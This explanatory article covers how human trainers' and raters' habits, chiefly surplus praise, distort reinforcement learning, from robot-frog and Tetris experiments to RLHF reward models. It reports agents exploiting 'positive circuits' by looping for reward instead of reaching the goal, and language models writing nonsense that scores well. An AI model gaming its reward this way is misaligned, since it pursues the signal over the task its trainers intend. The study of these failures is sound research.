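# How Human Trainers' Reluctance to Criticise and Reward Habits Distort What AI Systems Learn

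## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Training from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which an AI system learns from people's judgments of its behaviour. Developers use it for goals that people recognise easily but find hard to write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a simulated robot's backflip. Most of these methods treat each judgment as a measurement, perhaps with some error, of how good the behaviour was. But people tend to praise more than they punish, they use a reward as a hint about the next step, they judge an act against the learner's usual performance, and they may go easier on an agent they feel sorry for. Each of these habits can change what the system learns to do.

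*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes a small experiment that shows how human feedback becomes a training signal. Knox and Stone recruited people online to train Kermitbot, a simulated robot frog that has to find water in a 30-cell maze. The shortest route is 19 steps. The frog takes a step about every 800 milliseconds, and the trainer cannot steer it. The forward-slash key gives reward and flashes the screen blue, while the "z" key gives punishment and flashes it red. The program records each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1, though trainers were not told these numbers. They were told that rapid presses send a stronger signal and that a small delay does no harm, but otherwise worked out for themselves how to reward the frog.

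Chatbot companies collect a different kind of judgment. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did it. A crowdworker types a request, sees two possible replies, and picks the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continues from the chosen reply, and the worker chooses again at the next turn.

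A *trainer*, such as the person at Kermitbot's keys, gives an agent feedback while it acts. A *rater*, such as the crowdworker, scores or compares finished outputs.

### States, actions and rewards

The terms used to describe both scenes come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by acting and receiving rewards. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, which for Kermitbot is the cell it occupies. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, and Kermitbot can move up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "in the start cell, go up". A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state, such as the +1 from pressing the slash key.

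An agent may also care about rewards still to come. Its *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards it expects from now on:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 3 if γ is 1, 2.71 if γ is 0.9, and 1 if γ is 0, because only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0. Changing γ can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose a left turn earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards, while a right turn earns nothing at once and 2 a step later. An agent with γ = 0 turns left, but an agent with γ = 0.9 turns right, because the right turn is then worth 1.8 and the left turn only 1.

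For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. Training often treats each reply as the final step, so there are no later scores to discount.

Knox and Stone distinguish the *task objective* from the *learning objective*. The task objective is what the trainer wants, in this case a frog that reaches the water quickly. The learning objective is what the algorithm maximises, some function of the key presses. In several of their experiments, agents did very well on the learning objective but failed the task.

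### TAMER: learning to predict the trainer

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), one of the simplest ways to turn a trainer's key presses into an agent's behaviour. It works in three steps.

TAMER first estimates which action each press was about. People need time to react, so the agent may have moved on by the time a press arrives. TAMER therefore spreads the reward over recent actions, in proportion to the chance that each was the target. In one test task, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill, acting about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each press was a response to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before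 it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

TAMER then fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward for any action in any state. After each press, it compares the predicted reward with the actual one and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The model also predicts rewards in situations where the trainer has never given feedback.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It does no further planning, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer can see that a move leads into a dead end and punish it immediately. Each press would then already reflect the long-term consequences, so adding up future presses would be unnecessary.

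Nine people used the method to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines a game on average, when most competing algorithms had barely begun to learn. Some of those algorithms did far better than the agents after hundreds or thousands of games. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program.

For the Kermitbot experiments, Knox and Stone kept the steps that assign credit and predict reward, but replaced the last step with planning ahead for predicted rewards. They used discount factors from 0 to 1, which let them see how the same kind of human feedback works under different learning objectives.

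### Preference-based fine-tuning

Language models first learn from large amounts of text. Developers then adjust them towards outputs that people prefer, a stage called *preference-based fine-tuning*. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant method for doing this.

The modern method was developed on video games and simulated robots rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents without thousands of hours of human feedback. They showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. In some domains, people found comparing clips easier than giving a numerical score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. A program then learned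 a reward function to explain the answers, and the agent learned to maximise that reward, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did.

To get from choices to scores, the method needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each output a score r and says:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance that the rater picks A. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

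A *reward model* is trained on human judgments to predict how highly people would score an output. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, r. Training adjusts the model until the probabilities computed from its scores fit the raters' choices. For each comparison, the loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the preferred reply one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31; if it scores that reply one point lower, the loss is 1.31. To collect comparisons faster for *InstructGPT*, an early OpenAI model of this type, labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

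The formula uses only the differences between replies' scores. Adding five points to every score would leave each prediction unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The InstructGPT team shifted the scale so that replies written by its labelers averaged zero.

The language model then trains to produce replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. For a prompt x and a reply y, training maximises the average of:

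r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the current model gives the reply, π_start(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 0.23 points. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used a penalty of this kind. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty, language models often end up writing nonsense that scores well.

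Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Coyne notes is growing in popularity, adjusts the language model using the raters' comparisons themselves, so it still learns from what they chose.

### Ratings, thumbs and comparisons

A rater can also judge one reply at a time. When the InstructGPT labelers evaluated the finished models, they rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7. Many chatbots let users give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

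Rating replies individually can capture how much better one is than another, which a comparison loses. Casper and colleagues give an example in which a rater always values type A replies at 1. The rater values type B replies at 10 after noticing their merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The average value of B is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a model trained on those comparisons will favour A.

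To rate an output, a person needs a standard for what deserves a 5 or a thumbs up. Casper and colleagues note that people find such scores harder to give than comparisons, that different raters use the scale differently, and that the order in which examples appear affects the scores. Ratings also leave more room for *leniency*, which means scoring an output higher than one's own view of its quality warrants. If a rater adds a point to everything, all of that rater's scores are too high. In a comparison, the extra point would go to both replies and cancel out, so leniency matters only if one reply receives more of it than the other. Trainers with a reward key are in the same position as raters, because they judge one action at a time against an unwritten standard.

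None of these forms closely resembles how people correct each other in ordinary life. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider pairwise comparison a very limited kind of feedback, and point out that any kind must be translated into a signal that a learning algorithm can use. That translation can go wrong in many ways.

### Shared habits and random error

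Designers of these systems know that people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, people still choose the better clip more often than the worse one, though by a smaller margin, and more comparisons will recover the right order.

*Positive bias* is the tendency to give more reward than punishment, even when performance is poor, as when a trainer keeps pressing the slash key while Kermitbot wanders. *Guidance* is feedback meant to steer the next action, as when the trainer presses the key because the frog is facing the right corridor and ought to go in. *Policy-dependent feedback* changes with how well the learner currently behaves, so a step towards the water is rewarded in the first minute but not in the tenth. *Sympathy* would lead trainers to give milder feedback to an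 agent that seems hurt or distressed. Some of these habits are well documented in small interactive tasks like Kermitbot's, but there is little direct evidence that sympathy affects the training of language models.

Raters who are reluctant to criticise err in the same direction, so averaging their scores does not remove the error. Suppose raters mark a reply on a seven-point scale, each with a random error of typically 1.5 points, and all of them are also half a point too generous. Averaging nine raters reduces the random error to about 0.5 points, and averaging nine hundred reduces it to 0.05, but the extra half point remains however many raters are added.

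A habit can survive in this way even if only some raters have it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose choices shift because their work is distressing. If 20% of judgments come from raters affected in this way, and the distress makes them 15 percentage points likelier to pick a certain kind of reply, then a reply of that kind that should win half its comparisons will win 53% of them, however many judgments the company buys. The paper uses these figures to illustrate a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the real ones. The same arithmetic applies to any habit that pushes a fraction of raters in the same direction.

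Real preference data contain systematic errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency consistently favoured one side. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Hiring more people who did not click on the links would not have corrected this error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for confident ones among the common sources of error. None of this evidence measures positive bias or sympathy, but it makes it hard to assume that errors in human feedback will average out.

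Agreement between raters is a poor test for such habits, since raters may agree only because they share the same habit. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Low agreement may come from carelessness or real differences in taste.

Whether a trainer's habit does harm depends on how the algorithm interprets the feedback. The 2009 version of TAMER ignored moments without a key press, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention. The Kermitbot version updated its model at every step, so silence from the trainer counted as a reward of zero. Giving every action the same extra praise does no harm if the agent only compares immediate rewards, but an agent that adds up future rewards can collect more reward by going round in circles. Praise that fades as the learner improves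 misleads an algorithm that assumes a fixed standard, but it suits COACH, which treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour.

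## Why trainers praise more than they punish

In 2006, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that people who taught a simulated robot to bake a cake rewarded it far more often than they punished it. The researchers built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen to find out how untrained people teach a machine. The robot, Sophie, has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt with a reward of −1 and send the robot back to the start.

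The 18 trainers could send the robot feedback but not instructions. They dragged the mouse up to send a positive message, which appeared as a green box, or down to send a negative one, which appeared in red. The program turned each message into a reward between −1 and 1. The trainers earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task the robot could do by itself afterwards, so they had a reason to give feedback that worked. All but one of them succeeded in training the robot.

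On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive and the rest were punishments. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that trainers were responding to the robot's improvement, so they looked at the first quarter of each session, well before the robot behaved correctly. Most trainers were already giving mostly positive rewards. Knox and Stone, citing a later article on the same experiment, put the number at 16 of the 18. If trainers were equally likely to lean either way, at least 16 of 18 would favour praise in about one in 1,500 experiments.

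A high share of praise does not prove bias by itself, because a robot that makes a good move seven times in ten should receive praise about 70% of the time. The first-quarter result is therefore better evidence than the overall percentage, though it too comes from counting rewards without checking each one against the move it followed. Some positive messages may also have been hints about what the robot should pick up next, which would inflate the count.

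### Praise for agents that fail

Agents that never learn the task offer a stricter test, because improvement cannot explain why their trainers praise them. Knox and Stone looked for such cases in data from two earlier experiments. In one, which Knox, Glass and colleagues describe in *How humans teach agents*, 27 students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In the other, 19 people trained TAMER agents to drive a simulated car up a hill. For each trainer, Knox and Stone added up all the positive reward and all the negative reward, so a strong punishment counted for more than a weak one.

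Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative. The remaining one, who trained a car, gave equal amounts of each.

Eight of the 27 Tetris trainers trained agents that could not clear ten lines a game, and many of these agents averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more praise than punishment. It is hard to believe that agents this poor deserved more praise than punishment overall, though some of the praise may have been fair. The trainers were judging one piece at a time, and an agent that almost never completes a line may still place some pieces sensibly.

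### Four possible reasons

Thomaz and colleagues raised four possible explanations for the surplus of praise, and their first experiment did not test any of them.

Trainers may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement. A teacher who tells a child "well done" may be marking a correct answer, keeping up the child's spirits, or both. In the first version of the kitchen game, trainers had to use the same mouse movement for both messages. The robot's algorithm could not tell them apart, so it treated encouragement as evidence that the robot had just done the right thing.

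Trainers may also feel bad about punishing the robot, even if they do not think it needs encouragement. These trainers might stay silent after a bad move, which would raise the share of feedback that is praise without increasing the amount of praise.

Some trainers believe that praise teaches better, as several participants in the kitchen study said in interviews. Research on human learners gives this belief some support. Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) found that novices sought and responded to positive feedback, and experts to negative feedback, in areas that included language learning and environmental causes. Positive feedback increased the novices' commitment. Fong (2014), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Motivation*, combined 79 studies of children and adults and found that, compared with positive feedback, negative feedback lowered people's sense of competence and their interest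 in a task for its own sake. The effect was much smaller in comparison with neutral feedback.

There are therefore good reasons to encourage a human beginner. The kitchen robot, however, had no commitment to strengthen or interest to lose. It used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state, and it updated those estimates by the same rule after a punishment as after a reward. A trainer who held back a deserved punishment withheld information without any benefit to the robot.

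The fourth explanation is that the agent seems to ignore punishment. When a person punishes a Q-learning agent, it lowers its estimate of the action's value, but the change shows only when it next faces the same choice, often after a failed attempt has sent it back to the start. A trainer who punishes the robot for picking up the spoon may see it carry on with the spoon in its hand. The robot does not visibly react to praise either, but after praise nothing needs to change, so carrying on looks like the right response. The kitchen robot used negative feedback only to judge what it had already done, but in a follow-up paper, *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that such feedback is also about what should happen next.

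It is doubtful that unanswered punishment explains the whole surplus of praise, because most trainers already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training and would have had to give up on punishment very quickly. They kept giving feedback in general, with about 77 rewards for every 100 actions, and the rate rose over the first three quarters. Many described the robot as improving in sudden jumps, and some said they gave more feedback once they realised their feedback was helping.

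### What happened when the game changed

The explanations predict different results if the game changes. If trainers use praise to encourage the robot, giving them a separate way to encourage it should make their ordinary feedback more balanced. If they stop punishing because the robot doesn't react, a robot that does react should receive more punishment. The MIT group built both versions of the game.

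*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) describes the version of the robot that reacts to punishment. When a trainer sent a punishment stronger than −0.25, the robot reversed its last action if it could. It put down what it had picked up, picked up what it had put down, or turned back the way it had come. It could not reverse the use of one object on another, such as adding eggs to the bowl. The punishment also lowered the robot's estimate for the action, as before.

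Thomaz compared this version with the ordinary one in an online experiment with 97 people. Failed attempts during training fell from an average of 6.94 to 4.37, and actions before the first finished cake fell from about 209 to 165. The robot also needed to visit fewer different states, 42 instead of 48. Total actions in training fell from about 256 to 224, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

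These gains do not show why people praise so much. Undoing a bad action helps the robot directly by moving it away from trouble, and would do so even if trainers punished as often as before. None of the five measures in Thomaz's comparison counts praise and punishment.

Thomaz and Breazeal brought the kitchen experiments together in a 2008 article, "Teachable robots". In a summary of it for a collection of cognitive science notes, MacQuarrie (2012) reports that the undo response helped participants feel that their punishments were not being ignored. This suggests that some trainers of the original robot had felt ignored. The summary does not mention any change in how often people punished, so it does not show that this feeling caused the surplus of praise.

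The encouragement experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. In the 2006 paper, Thomaz and colleagues planned a version that would let people separate comments on the task, such as "That was good!", from general encouragement. According to MacQuarrie, the 2008 article reports on a game in which participants could direct a reward at the robot itself as well as at the situation, and this evened out the amounts of positive and negative reward. Of the four explanations, this result favours encouragement, because trainers who could encourage the robot separately no longer had to use their other feedback both to encourage it and to comment on the task.

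The summary gives no figures, so the size of the shift is unclear. The result is also consistent with trainers feeling uncomfortable about punishing, since people may find it easier to criticise a move when they can reassure the robot at the same time, as good teachers often do with students.

Encouragement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also praise more than they punish when they think nothing is learning from them. In the Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that the agent would learn from their feedback and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording, although the agent learned from both groups. The second group believed they had no learner to encourage, and they had no reason to expect a reaction to punishment. Yet both groups gave more positive than negative reward on average.

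Trainers also gave more positive reward than negative in a second Tetris experiment, in which some agents deliberately chose moves that they rated as poor. This was true even in the group where the agent chose such moves more often when the trainer's feedback became less frequent.

Some of this praise was probably deserved. In the second experiment, 47 of the 79 agents could clear more than 100 lines a game late in training, which takes many good moves. Knox and colleagues did not set out to study the balance of praise and punishment. They report that praise exceeded punishment in every group, but not whether the gap was smaller among people who thought they were watching a recording. Encouragement may therefore still be one cause of the extra praise, among others.

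### Reluctance to criticise other people

People also hold back bad news from each other, and psychologists studied this long before they studied robot trainers. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it the MUM effect in 1970, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". People may avoid giving bad news for many reasons that have little to do with the news, such as fear of blame or an awkward relationship with the recipient. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude such influences and show that an unpleasant message was enough to make people hold back.

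Later researchers found the effect even when the messenger would never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for its addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important. The pattern held in every city except Madrid. Finders could not expect thanks or blame from a stranger, so the wish to make a good impression is a poor explanation for the difference.

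*It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment on why people hesitate to pass on bad news. The 309 participants had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good, and the channel made no difference. If they had mainly worried about how they looked, they should have been more reluctant face to face. Contrary to earlier findings, the results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than concern for appearances. Other experiments suggest that messengers also want to protect their own mood.

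Performance appraisal is closer to what a trainer does, because it asks one person to judge another's work. Supervisors are reluctant to give feedback to struggling employees and often delay it, although these employees may need it most. When an appraisal form requires a score, supervisors can no longer stay silent, but they can still give a higher score than they think the work deserves. Such leniency is hard to prove from the scores alone, because nobody else knows what the supervisor really thinks. Experimental economists have compared written feedback with the evaluators' true opinions and found that the feedback was more positive.

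### What carries over to machines

The fear of causing distress can carry over to training an agent only if the trainer responds to the agent as if it could be distressed, though the trainer need not believe that it has feelings. The trainers in the kitchen study knew that Sophie was a character in a game, but Thomaz and colleagues concluded that they still treated it socially, even though the researchers had added no behaviour designed to encourage this. The postcard experiment also shows that people can spare someone they know almost nothing about. But the stranger who got the postcard was a person rather than a robot in a game, so the experiments on bad news make it plausible, but do not show, that trainers feel uncomfortable punishing agents.

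Some of the reasons for leniency at work do not apply to training machines. A supervisor has to work with the employee the next day, and harsh criticism may damage morale or start a dispute. Someone who trains a robot frog online for a few minutes does not face these problems, because the frog will not argue or do worse work out of resentment.

People are also more willing to pass on bad news about someone to an uninvolved third party than to the person concerned. A trainer with a punishment key sends criticism to the agent and watches what it does next. A rater who scores chatbot replies sends the scores to the chatbot's developer, which is more like telling a third party. If the same pattern holds here, raters should be less reluctant to criticise than trainers, but research on messages between people cannot establish that it does.

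The same amount of kindness in feedback can also mislead an algorithm more than a person. In the experiments on written feedback, recipients expected evaluators to be kinder than their true opinions, and adjusted for it. An employee whose manager calls everything "excellent" learns to treat "good" as a warning. TAMER and Q-learning treat a reward of +1 as worth +1, whoever gives it, unless a designer adds a correction.

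### When trainers turn negative

Human trainers do not always praise more than they punish. In one experiment with Kermitbot, the robot frog in the maze, Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to train frogs with different discount factors. Of the 42 trainers whose feedback they analysed, two thirds gave more positive reward than negative.

The balance between positive and negative reward depended heavily on the frog's discount factor. All ten people whose frogs had a discount factor of 0 gave more positive than negative reward. At 0.7, five of the eight trainers did so, two gave mostly negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. At 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more negative than positive reward. Trainers were not told to change their approach, and the frogs looked the same on the screen.

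The frogs with high discount factors, which give more weight to future rewards, often did not do what their trainers praised them for. One trainer whose frog had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

These far-sighted frogs also performed worse, so their trainers had more bad behaviour to punish, which may account for part of the change. But the eight trainers whose Tetris agents played very badly also had plenty to punish, and they still gave more praise than punishment. Praise did affect their TAMER agents, immediately making placements similar to the praised one more likely. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants were different, but it suggests that poor performance alone is not enough to make trainers punish more than they praise, and that they also need to see that praise isn't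 working.

Trainers seem to pay attention to whether their feedback has any effect. In the kitchen game, where punishment brought no visible reaction, people mostly praised. In the maze, some trainers turned to punishment when praise stopped working for them. People seem to start inclined to praise, partly to encourage the agent, and then shift towards whichever kind of feedback works. A designer therefore cannot remove the bias by subtracting the same amount of praise from every trainer's feedback, because the excess depends partly on the algorithm they are training.

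## How surplus praise teaches an agent to avoid the goal

When an agent plans ahead, surplus praise can make finishing a task worth less than putting it off. Many training tasks end at a goal, such as the water in Kermitbot's maze, and the praise ends there too. If a loop of behaviour brings more reward than punishment on each lap, the agent can keep collecting reward as long as it avoids the goal. Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* in 2012. Researchers who write reward formulas by hand had discussed such loops in the 1990s, but Knox and Stone knew of nobody who had connected them with human praise.

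A *positive circuit* is a loop that returns the agent to where it started with a net gain in reward. Even a careful trainer who rewards every step towards the water and punishes every step away from it creates a circuit if the punishments are a little weaker than the rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose a trainer gives Kermitbot 1 point for each of the 19 correct steps to the water and another 10 points on arrival. The trainer often doesn't penalise a backward step, so the frog loses only 0.2 points on average for stepping back. It can walk to the water, which ends the *episode* (one attempt at a task), or it can step forward and back forever, gaining 0.8 points every two steps.

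With a discount factor of γ, the two returns are:

walk = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁸ + 10γ¹⁸

loop = 1 − 0.2γ + γ² − 0.2γ³ + … = (1 − 0.2γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Walk to the water | Loop for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.99 | 25.7 | 40.3 |
| 1 | 29 | no limit |

The frog walks to the water when the discount factor is 0.9, but loops when it is 0.99. The trainer's feedback is the same in both cases, but the frog gives future rewards more weight at 0.99. At 0.9, the 19 steps of the walk carry 86% of the total weight the frog gives to present and future steps, so it has little to gain from looping. At 0.99, they carry only 17%.

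The prize at the goal may have to be much bigger to make the frog finish. With a discount factor of 0.99, a frog one step from the water can earn 11 points by finishing or about 39.7 by turning back and looping. Arrival would have to bring about 39 extra points, rather than 10, before finishing earned more. With a discount factor of 1, no prize is large enough, because the frog always gains by doing one more lap first.

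### Experiments with a car and a maze

Knox and Stone first looked for the problem in the old records of the 19 people who had trained simulated cars. They built a fixed model of each trainer's rewards from that trainer's record. New agents then learned from these models under 15 different discount factors. Each agent made 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps, and Knox and Stone measured its performance over the last 500 attempts.

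At a discount factor of 1, all 19 trainer models led to the worst possible performance, with the car running out of time on all of those 500 attempts. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the same result. Yet for every trainer model, the agent earned more predicted reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Agents with a factor of 1 often drove well at first and then got worse with practice. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each was repeating a circuit.

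These trainers had taught agents that cared only about immediate reward, so they might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. The Kermitbot experiment removed this doubt, because each person trained a frog that already used the discount factor under test.

The frog ran on VI-TAMER, which adds a standard planning method called value iteration to TAMER's reward predictions. Value iteration keeps an estimate V of the return from each cell and repeatedly revises it:

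V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

R(s, a) is the predicted reward for action a in cell s, and s′ is the cell where that action leads. The program updates all 30 cells every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per step, so the frog's behaviour stays close to the best possible for the reward it currently predicts. If the frog fails to reach the water, the likely cause is that predicted reward.

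The five groups used discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, and each had 7 to 10 trainers. Training stopped once the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Fewer frogs reached the water all five times with a factor of 1 than with a factor of 0, and this difference was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.9 was fairly unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03), while the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance.

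The frogs that failed had received more praise, relative to punishment, than the frogs that succeeded. At each discount factor, no frog reached the water if its ratio of reward to punishment was above a certain threshold. This threshold was lower at higher discount factors, which give more weight to future rewards.

Because the maze is so small, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's reward model for loops that yield a net gain in reward. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). A preview in their 2014 article gives 86.6%, which does not match the count. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half created such a loop. The seven trainers who avoided them were all heavily negative, giving less than 0.63 points of reward for each point of punishment.

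All ten trainers in the group with a discount factor of 0 created circuits, but their frogs did best. A circuit does harm only if the agent looks far enough ahead to value it.

### Do trainers notice and break the loop?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found the same loops in a different task. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, they asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house without entering the garden. Each dog took one step, and the person responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers added up each person's feedback for a six-step round trip along the path, down through the garden and back to the start. The trip earned a net reward from 36 of the 39 people, and the average was 1.20 points.

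The people in the first experiment never saw the same dog twice, so they had no chance to see a bad habit form. In a second experiment, 37 people each taught a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog was scripted to improve, do the task perfectly on days six and seven, and make the round trip on day eight. The trainers had begun to reduce their praise for correct steps, but 24 of them still gave the round trip a net reward.

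Trainers may leave a circuit in place even when the learner exploits it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, ran three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the virtual dog or child actually learned from the feedback. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated each reward or punishment as a sign that the last step was right or wrong. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but the reward-maximisers often failed to go inside because they could earn more by going back and walking the path again. Their trainers cut praise for correct steps no more than the other trainers did.

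This result can still be consistent with the Kermitbot experiment, in which trainers of far-sighted frogs became more negative, because the two studies measured different things. Ho and colleagues tracked praise for correct steps, while Knox and Stone compared total reward with total punishment. A trainer who keeps praising good steps but punishes bad ones harder would fit both results. A trainer can break a circuit this way only if the punishments outweigh all the praise on the lap, and most Kermitbot trainers did not punish enough to do that.

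### Making the agent short-sighted

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. With a factor of 0, the frog in the worked example compares a step worth 1 with one worth −0.2, always takes the better step and reaches the water.

Designers had used this remedy for years, apparently without noticing a pattern. When a programmer writes the reward formula, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone checked earlier projects that used human reward, asking some of the researchers for unpublished settings, and found lower values in most of them. The kitchen robot Sophie used 0.75, and others used between 0.7 and 0.9. A project on controlling an artificial limb used 0.99, but each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of an immediate one.

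A far-sighted agent that can plan needs only a reward at the water to work out a route from anywhere in the maze. With a discount factor of 0, the same reward teaches an agent only the last step, so the trainer has to micromanage, teaching every other step separately. This agent learns what to do in each place but not what the task is for, so it may get lost if someone blocks the usual route. It also cannot find a better route than the one its trainer has in mind.

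### Letting the task continue

The other remedy lets the agent look far ahead but no longer treats the goal as the end of all reward. In a *continuing task*, the frog returns to the start after reaching the water, and its calculation counts the rewards that follow as consequences of having arrived. The game can look the same to the trainer, since the frog already went back to the start after each arrival.

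In the worked example, one trip to the water is worth 25.7 points at a discount factor of 0.99, and the next trip begins 19 steps later. The return from making the trip again and again is therefore:

25.7 / (1 − 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 148

The loop is still worth 40.3, so the frog now does better by finishing. It earns about 1.5 points per step on the route and only 0.4 in the loop.

In a continuing task, extra reward is also harmless if the trainer gives the same amount at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding one point per step raises the value of every course of behaviour by 100 points, so their ranking stays the same. In the version that ends at the water, the extra point would add 100 to the loop but only 17.4 to the walk. If the trainer gives extra reward unevenly, the agent could still prefer a loop that earns more reward per step than the route.

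Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this one change and 107 trainers. Frogs with discount factors below 1 did about equally well, and the group at 0.99 had the highest share that reached the water all five times. Praise and success now tended to go together, as one would expect from sensible feedback, though this was statistically clear only for factors up to 0.9. The group with a factor of 1 did worse because, at that setting, endless net praise adds up to infinity, so the frog has no sound way to compare the route with the loop.

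Looking ahead also helped the frogs reach the water when they started off their usual route or found it blocked. Knox and Stone took the frogs that had learned the task and started them from each of ten cells off the usual route. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 frogs found the water from all ten. They then blocked the usual route near the water. Nine of the 19 frogs at 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at factors below 0.9. Some frogs may have explored more of the maze during training, which could explain part of the advantage in the first test.

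### Larger tasks and untried actions

VI-TAMER can revise its estimate for every cell many times per step because there are only 30 cells. In larger tasks an agent has to choose which estimates to update, and many common algorithms concentrate on situations close to the current one. To test the effect of this, Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER, which simulates possible 40-step paths from the frog's current cell and updates the estimates for moves along the way. Nearby moves therefore receive far more updates than distant ones.

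This change slowed learning badly when the task was continuing and the discount factor was 0.99. The typical frog took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 under VI-TAMER. Frogs were also much less likely to reach the water ten times before training ended (p = 0.0001).

Knox and Stone suspect that surplus praise causes the problem by interacting with the starting values. All the frog's estimates begin at zero. Since most feedback is positive, updates tend to push the estimates for nearby cells above zero, while the estimates for cells the planner has not reached stay at zero. Familiar cells then look better than unfamiliar ones, so the frog keeps going back to them. It rarely gets near the water, so the trainer has little chance to reward moves toward it.

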